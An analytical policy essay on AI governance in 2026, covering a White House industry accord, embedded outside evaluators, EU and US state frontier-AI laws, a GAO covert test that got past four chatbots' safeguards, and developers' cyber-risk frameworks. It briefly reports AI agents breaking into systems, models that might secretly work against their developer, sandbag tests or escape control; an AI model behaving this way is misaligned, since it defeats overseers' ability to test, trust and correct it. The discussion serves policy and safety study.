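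Maxwell and colleagues also found support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. Companies released less of these chemicals as the threat of regulation rose. The researchers used membership in conservation groups to measure that threat, which is indirect because a place with more conservationists may also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution.

The theory predicts that AI developers will promise most when a law looks likely, and that their efforts will fade if the threat of a law recedes. An accident should produce new promises because it makes campaigning for a law easier. In Lyon's example, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American chemical industry's trade association then created a programme called Responsible Care that its members had to join. The AI companies' promises of September 2026 likewise followed break-ins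 by their own agents, though the break-ins may also have frightened the executives for reasons unrelated to politics.

The reassuring result about the public's welfare depends on people knowing how much restraint developers actually provide. If developers appear to offer restraint worth 6 but provide only 2, the public doesn't campaign and ends up with 4 less than a campaign would have won. Outsiders can't see whether an AI developer skipped a test before a release, whereas they can measure a chemical plant's emissions. Campaigning later is also worth less if the harm is irreversible, as it may be after a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights.

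A single company may instead want a law because it would gain an advantage over its competitors. DuPont, the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), volunteered in 1988 to stop making them after new evidence that they damage the ozone layer. Governments then tightened an international agreement from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained because it was well ahead in developing substitutes. Vance suspects AI companies that ask for regulation of roughly the same motive. But Lyon judged that the environmental benefits of the phase-out probably outweighed any loss of competition, so a company's selfish reasons for supporting a rule don't make the rule bad.

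Lyon was less hopeful about voluntary programmes run by governments. Industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of legislation, but American agencies tend to set up voluntary programmes after political resistance has defeated stronger measures. In 1993, for example, the Clinton administration gave up on an energy tax and turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes to address climate change. Companies that expect a friendly programme to replace a failed bill have more reason to fight the bill and less reason to restrain themselves beforehand.

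### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

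The signatories promised four layers of control, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). First, each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team would check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls independently. Fourth, an independent board committee would receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

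Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed the accord as a significant step because every major American developer had committed to it. This breadth is an advantage over a single company's framework, because a careful developer loses less business to a careless one if both have the same controls. Unlike the June order, the accord also covers more than cyber capability, and it applies while a model is still in training.

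The outside audit may be weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to block only the most blatant hacking requests, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended, even though it is too weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not set a single testing method or create a common government-appointed auditor. None of the four layers makes a release depend on the auditor's findings, so the accord adds no equivalent to the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high.

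CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The 2023 commitments were a stopgap until regulation arrived, but the new text says only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Earlier on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. He later told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation.

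In Lyon's terms, this resembles a government programme that takes the place of a law, so one would expect weak commitments. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to new state laws and to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes many of the accord's principles. The companies therefore still have some reason to show that they can police themselves. They would have less if the administration succeeded in overriding state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, a proposal described in an automatically generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

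The accord could also create an antitrust problem that a statute might avoid. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and antitrust law restricts agreements among rivals. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

In early December the companies were still planning how to carry out the accord. CNA reported that at the 3 December meeting that set dates for the auditors and board reviews, they also agreed to form the internal teams and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by the end of the year. A fuller version of the same Reuters report, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, adds that they committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Some of these steps will change little, since many developers already have safety teams.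 Still, outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates, while the one-page text gave them nothing to check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more demanding promise in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic described their access as comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI.

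This is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach. An evaluator with such access could learn much of what the developer knows, which would reduce outsiders' usual disadvantage. No law required the companies to make the offer, and they could change the arrangements quickly as they learned what worked.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of the security firm Black Hills called this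 exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, replied in effect that METR's six researchers would be too few to audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

The companies were also negotiating over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, partly because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic responded that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it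 kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

A developer has secrets worth protecting, and an evaluator who later works for a competitor could share them with the new employer. But the same information may show both how the model was trained and why it is dangerous. When the company decides what to redact, readers have to trust its judgement about what the evaluator was supposed to check.

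In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and one of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were afraid to.

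OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a detailed review by the blogger thezvi, gives the terms of the agreements.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
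| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader second assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

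Apollo's terms partly address the worry about censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff exchange messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a release decision, this is the most serious gap, because an outsider could confirm that the tests were good without knowing whether managers acted on them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to go further in an eight-week assessment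 in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

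## The case for binding rules on testing and release

Supporters of binding rules mostly approve of what the companies have promised, but they object that a company can rewrite its promises under competitive pressure. California's legislature made a milder complaint in 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI safety. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

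### Why competition weakens a promise

Suppose two developers have each promised to hold back any model above a threshold until stronger safeguards are ready. Both now have such a model, and the safeguards will take another month. The table shows one developer's profit for that month, in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented, and the same ones apply to its rival.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
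|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 100 | 40 |
| Developer releases | 140 | 70 |

Whatever its rival does, the developer earns more by releasing. It earns $40 million more if the rival waits and $30 million more if the rival releases. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had waited.

Now add a fine *F* for breaking the promise, and let *q* be the chance that the state detects the breach and collects the fine. The developer will wait regardless of what its rival does if

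*q* × *F* > 40.

If the state catches half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed $80 million.

The risk of a bad reputation can partly deter companies from breaking their promises, as a fine would. Two companies that expect to compete over many future models may also keep their promises to avoid starting a race. But each then has to know whether the other waited until its safeguards were ready, which is hard to see from outside.

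### Rules that also bind the government

Officials can currently influence a release without following any published procedure, so a developer may not know beforehand what will lead to a restriction, how long it will last or where to appeal. A statute could settle all of this, and it would protect companies equally, whether or not they are on good terms with the administration. Anthropic called for codified rules in June 2026, the same month the government restricted its models and OpenAI's.

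The statute would have to be clear, though. If Congress copied the reportedly vague terms of the unpublished federal framework into law, developers would still be unsure what was required of them and could also be penalized for violating it.

### Three proposals that go by one name

People who call for binding rules may want the law to require developers to follow their own frameworks, to require them to submit to outside testing, or to let the government refuse a release. These proposals would affect a release decision in very different ways.

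Suppose a new model can break into a company's network without help. If the law only requires the developer to follow its own framework, releasing the model is illegal only if that framework requires safeguards the developer hasn't built. A law requiring outside testing would make it more likely that someone else discovers the ability, but the developer could still release the model. An official or judge with the power to refuse a release could stop it even if the developer's framework allowed it.

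Lawmakers can also combine the proposals, and a law can require outsiders to audit a company's conduct without requiring them to test its models.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

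The details are in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. A signatory writes a safety framework and may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable under that framework. The risks it must examine include cyberattacks. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones.

The signatory then sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report gives the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model reaches the EU market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report does not start a waiting period, and the developer needs no approval to release the model.

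Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Even a 10% chance of paying that would be an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the $40 million temptation in the example above.

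Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the act's duties. The code gets its force from the act and supplies most of the detail on how to meet those duties.

### The three state laws

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

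Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, and its framework must describe them and how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release.

A company must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new model, so the state may first see the report on the day of release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

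Deploying means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company that gives a model to selected security teams for their own work would therefore seem to owe the report that day, rather than weeks later at general release. Publishing a model's weights also counts as deployment, whereas the federal framework reportedly excludes open models.

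These laws leave out a release ban that legislators in California and New York had earlier passed. California's SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

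Illinois then passed a law that requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on frameworks and reports. The bill passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported, and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

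The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules address evaluators' concern about Anthropic choosing a business partner to assess it. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

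However, the audit checks whether the company followed its framework. It does not test the model, and its timing is not tied to releases. An auditor could arrive ten months after a dangerous model came out and find that the company had complied.

| Law | Due before or at release | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks; a model report from signatories | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
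| California SB 53 | Transparency report with risk assessments | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar transparency report | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | A similar transparency report; framework duty and yearly audits begin in 2028 | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

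From 2027, Illinois also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This differs from a licence because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the model does not have to pass a test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Developers therefore have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks in California and under the EU code, and a similar duty is coming in Illinois. Only the EU code requires outside testing, and it allows exceptions. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but no regulator in the table has to approve a model before release.

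#### What the states count as a catastrophe

The state laws cover fewer cyberattacks than their titles suggest. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal directs each step while the model writes the exploits probably falls outside the definition, even if it shuts down a hospital network. Limited releases of cyber models are supposed to prevent this kind of misuse.

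The limit of 10^26 operations also measures the computing power used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. A model trained with less might be very good at hacking and not be covered by the law, while testing on the NSA's classified benchmark could still reveal its ability. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller models may become dangerous and that it might then need to pass another law.

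### How a law makes a framework enforceable

Before SB 53, a developer that released a model against its own framework had broken a promise and might lose some trust, but now it may also have broken the law. Suppose its framework requires a certain filter for any model that can find zero-day flaws, and managers release such a model without it. The transparency report must summarise the relevant assessment, and materially false statements about compliance are a separate violation. An employee responsible for assessing these risks can report the breach to the state's attorney general, who can then sue for a penalty. The law bars the company from retaliating against the employee.

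The law and the framework complement each other. The law has no capability threshold of its own, so without the framework the attorney general would have little to enforce. The law adds the penalty that the framework lacks and still lets the company update its tests quickly. John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute makes a similar case in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

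But the same arrangement gives a company a reason to promise less. An attorney general can enforce "we will not release a model that completes this test" more easily than "we will apply appropriate safeguards," so a careful lawyer would prefer the second. The laws limit this by listing the subjects that a framework must cover, but they do not require a particular level of safety. A company that publishes an empty framework may also embarrass itself.

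A company can also change its framework. California's law requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but not before acting on it. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model that day and publish its reasons at the end of the month. The change would at least become public, and the company could not lawfully mislead people about it in the transparency report.

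The penalties are a more serious weakness. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and would hardly affect the choice between waiting and releasing in the example above, where the gain was $30 million to $40 million. The state laws must therefore work mainly by exposing breaches to customers, investors and the press. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) judged SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asked whether a law centred on disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risks.

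#### When one rule counts as another

Illinois also lets developers comply with its act by following federal rules instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its requirements are substantially equivalent and include independent audits and incident reporting. A developer that chooses this route violates Illinois law if it breaks the federal document's requirements, even when the document was originally only guidance.

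The June order does not call for audits or incident reports from developers, so the federal testing framework would be unlikely to qualify, based on what is public. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly came closer to treating a testing agreement as a substitute. Under that bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could satisfy one of its duties by making a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency or by agreeing to the EU code's safety requirements.

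Provisions that let compliance with one set of rules count toward another save companies from doing the same work twice. They are safe only if both sets of rules protect against the same thing. For example, a government cyber test could replace another cyber test, but not an audit of whether managers followed the company's framework.

### A covert test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, published the results of a test of the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users in the spring without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and the other two to one in which an attack on the electrical grid causes economic harm.

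All four chatbots resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests or suspending accounts. But the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The investigators checked what they safely could with experts and concluded that the plans were largely viable.

The investigators tested each chatbot only once. GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the companies. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans did not come entirely from the chatbots. They used the versions available to consumers that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

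Anthropic's best objection was that GAO had no baseline. Measuring how much a chatbot helps an attacker would mean comparing its users with similar people who did the same task with only a search engine. GAO accepted that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO argued that work that could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. That would be a large effect, but without a comparison group the time saved is an estimate.

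All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarises their other replies:

| Company | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It assumes that any single safeguard can fail, and so uses several layers |
| Google | It described its checks before launch and pointed to its ban on dangerous uses |
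| OpenAI | It found that three responses fell short of its policies; GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had produced them |
| SpaceXAI, which owns Grok | It treats paid American accounts, which GAO used, as less risky than free or foreign ones |

OpenAI's retest shows that the company fixed those particular failures, but the retest can't show how Astra would respond to an investigator who kept looking for new ways past the safeguards.

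The test is good evidence that safeguards on widely used products could fail against a determined user. It supports outside testing in particular, because the companies did not choose the testers, limit their access or edit the report. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since these models were already public, and it did not involve hacking. GAO also ran it without a new law, using accounts that anyone could buy.

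The existing state laws would probably not have covered what GAO found. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not ordinary explosives. It also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form.

### What supporters want from Congress

Senator Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who requested the GAO test, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the Congress that begins in January 2027. She plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks and is considering whether to require stricter safety testing. "Congress must quickly take up and pass legislation to address AI safety threats," she said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. At the time, she had not proposed specific rules for releases.

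The American AI Security Act comes closest to giving the federal government the power to refuse a release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats.

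The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The June order leaves both points open. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

Another federal bill would give the final decision to a court. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian-language article relaying reports by Reuters and Politico, describes the bill, which would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and accept periodic independent assessments. Assessors who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work, and the department could then ask a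 judge to halt the model.

The danger would have to be foreseeable and as large as the catastrophes the state laws cover. It could come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No official acting alone could suspend a model. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflects proposals the company made earlier in the year.

Going to a judge gives the developer a hearing and makes political favouritism harder. But it is slower, and the government has to show that the danger is imminent. When tests of a model's abilities are inconclusive, the government might fail to show this even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA could recommend precautions before anyone had proved how dangerous the model was.

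On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Companies might support a federal law partly because it could replace differing state laws, so their calls for one do not show which of the three proposals they would accept.

Some critics want to improve the existing order without making it compulsory. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

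Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. A rural electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and an official would find it harder to favour a friendly firm. Neither change would stop a developer from refusing the test.

### Whether federal law will replace state law

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them. The technology industry wants one national standard so that companies do not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for state laws on frontier AI, which closely resemble one another and place their main duties on companies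 with more than $500 million in revenue.

Attempts to override state AI laws have so far had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the administration's main attempts since then have also not been statutes.

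However, political pressure can work without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Its requirements include risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would apply something like the Illinois model nationwide.

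Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves unclear what would happen to the Illinois audits, which a 2026 law requires but don't begin until 2028.

Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic supporter, is now rewriting it. On 19 November she published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding only state laws that are less protective. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

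Under a federal minimum, companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. A yearly audit and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents protect people in different ways, and a state could require one without the other.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Trump can still veto a bill, and if every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

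## How developers decide when a model's cyber capability is uncertain

Until Congress passes a law on frontier models, whether an American developer releases a model that might be dangerously good at hacking depends mainly on the developer's own safety framework. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyber capability, Google DeepMind's has one, and Anthropic's main policy has none. Anthropic still kept a model from the public in April 2026, largely because of the model's hacking skill.

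### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far higher than the one in California's definition of a catastrophe. The framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

A model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits how many cyberattacks people can carry out. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the search for useful vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. The worry is mostly about the number of attacks, since a gang with enough skilled people for ten break-ins a month could use such a model to attempt a thousand.

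The Critical level is for a new kind of threat. A model with the right tools reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find zero-day flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

The High and Critical levels are closer together than they look. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High models as ones that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions. By that account, a model that can break into one or two well-defended systems is High, and one that can break into "many" by itself is Critical, but the framework doesn't define "many" with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version,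 raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on each new frontier model. Like CAISI's testers, they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming. The group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. It then reviews the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model.

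OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. The company's leadership appoints the group's members. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get it, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use. A model rated Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough at that level, so the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified them.

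OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and EU law. The second document defines cyber risk more broadly, including making large, sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious newcomers.

### Google DeepMind's one level and Anthropic's gap

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single "critical capability level" for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added lower levels for significant but less than severe harm in some other areas, but not in cyber.

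Google DeepMind relies mainly on "early warning evaluations". It sets an alert threshold that is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. When that happens, staff assess how close the model is to that level, with outside experts if needed. If they find that the model is still far from it and the risks are acceptable, they may change the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by changing what triggers one.

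Once a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. "The appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, must accept the safety case before the model goes to outsiders. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the governance section thin and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

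Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned models, and one for automated research. A model that only turned ordinary criminals into excellent hackers would cross none of them, though one that hacked Anthropic's own systems to sabotage its work might fall under the sabotage threshold.

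Anthropic can still guard against the danger by taking precautions that its policy does not require. The policy leaves legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, to separate compliance documents. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report, which must cover at least the four listed threats and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide how to proceed with a model's development and release.

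| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | One critical capability level | None in the main policy |
| Evidence | Automated tests, expert "deep dives" and overall judgement | Early-warning tests and expert assessment; a safety case at the critical level | Risk Reports, which need not cover cyber misuse |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
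| Needed before release | High: safeguards against misuse. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A level of remaining risk that the company accepts | Nothing specific to cyber |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also differ on when safeguards against cyber misuse must be in place, which matters after the Hugging Face break-in. Google DeepMind requires them only when it gives outsiders access to a model. OpenAI requires them earlier for a Critical model, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Google DeepMind covers part of that danger separately, by reviewing whether a model could evade human control during internal use.

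All three companies can also take rivals' releases into account. If another developer releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release would add little risk. OpenAI can lower its requirements in that situation, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and a separate trust must approve the Risk Report if this kind of argument plays a major part. The same model could therefore need stronger safeguards before such a rival release than after it.

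### Showing danger and ruling it out

One success, such as breaking into a fully updated browser while experts watch, is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped too early, or the model may have performed badly on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

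For many models, developers have neither proof of danger nor convincing evidence against it. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, though for AI research rather than hacking. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating research, but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for such models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

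When the evidence shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, the company's decision depends on the burden of proof. The company releases the model as planned if someone has to show danger before restricting it, but restricts it if someone has to show safety first.

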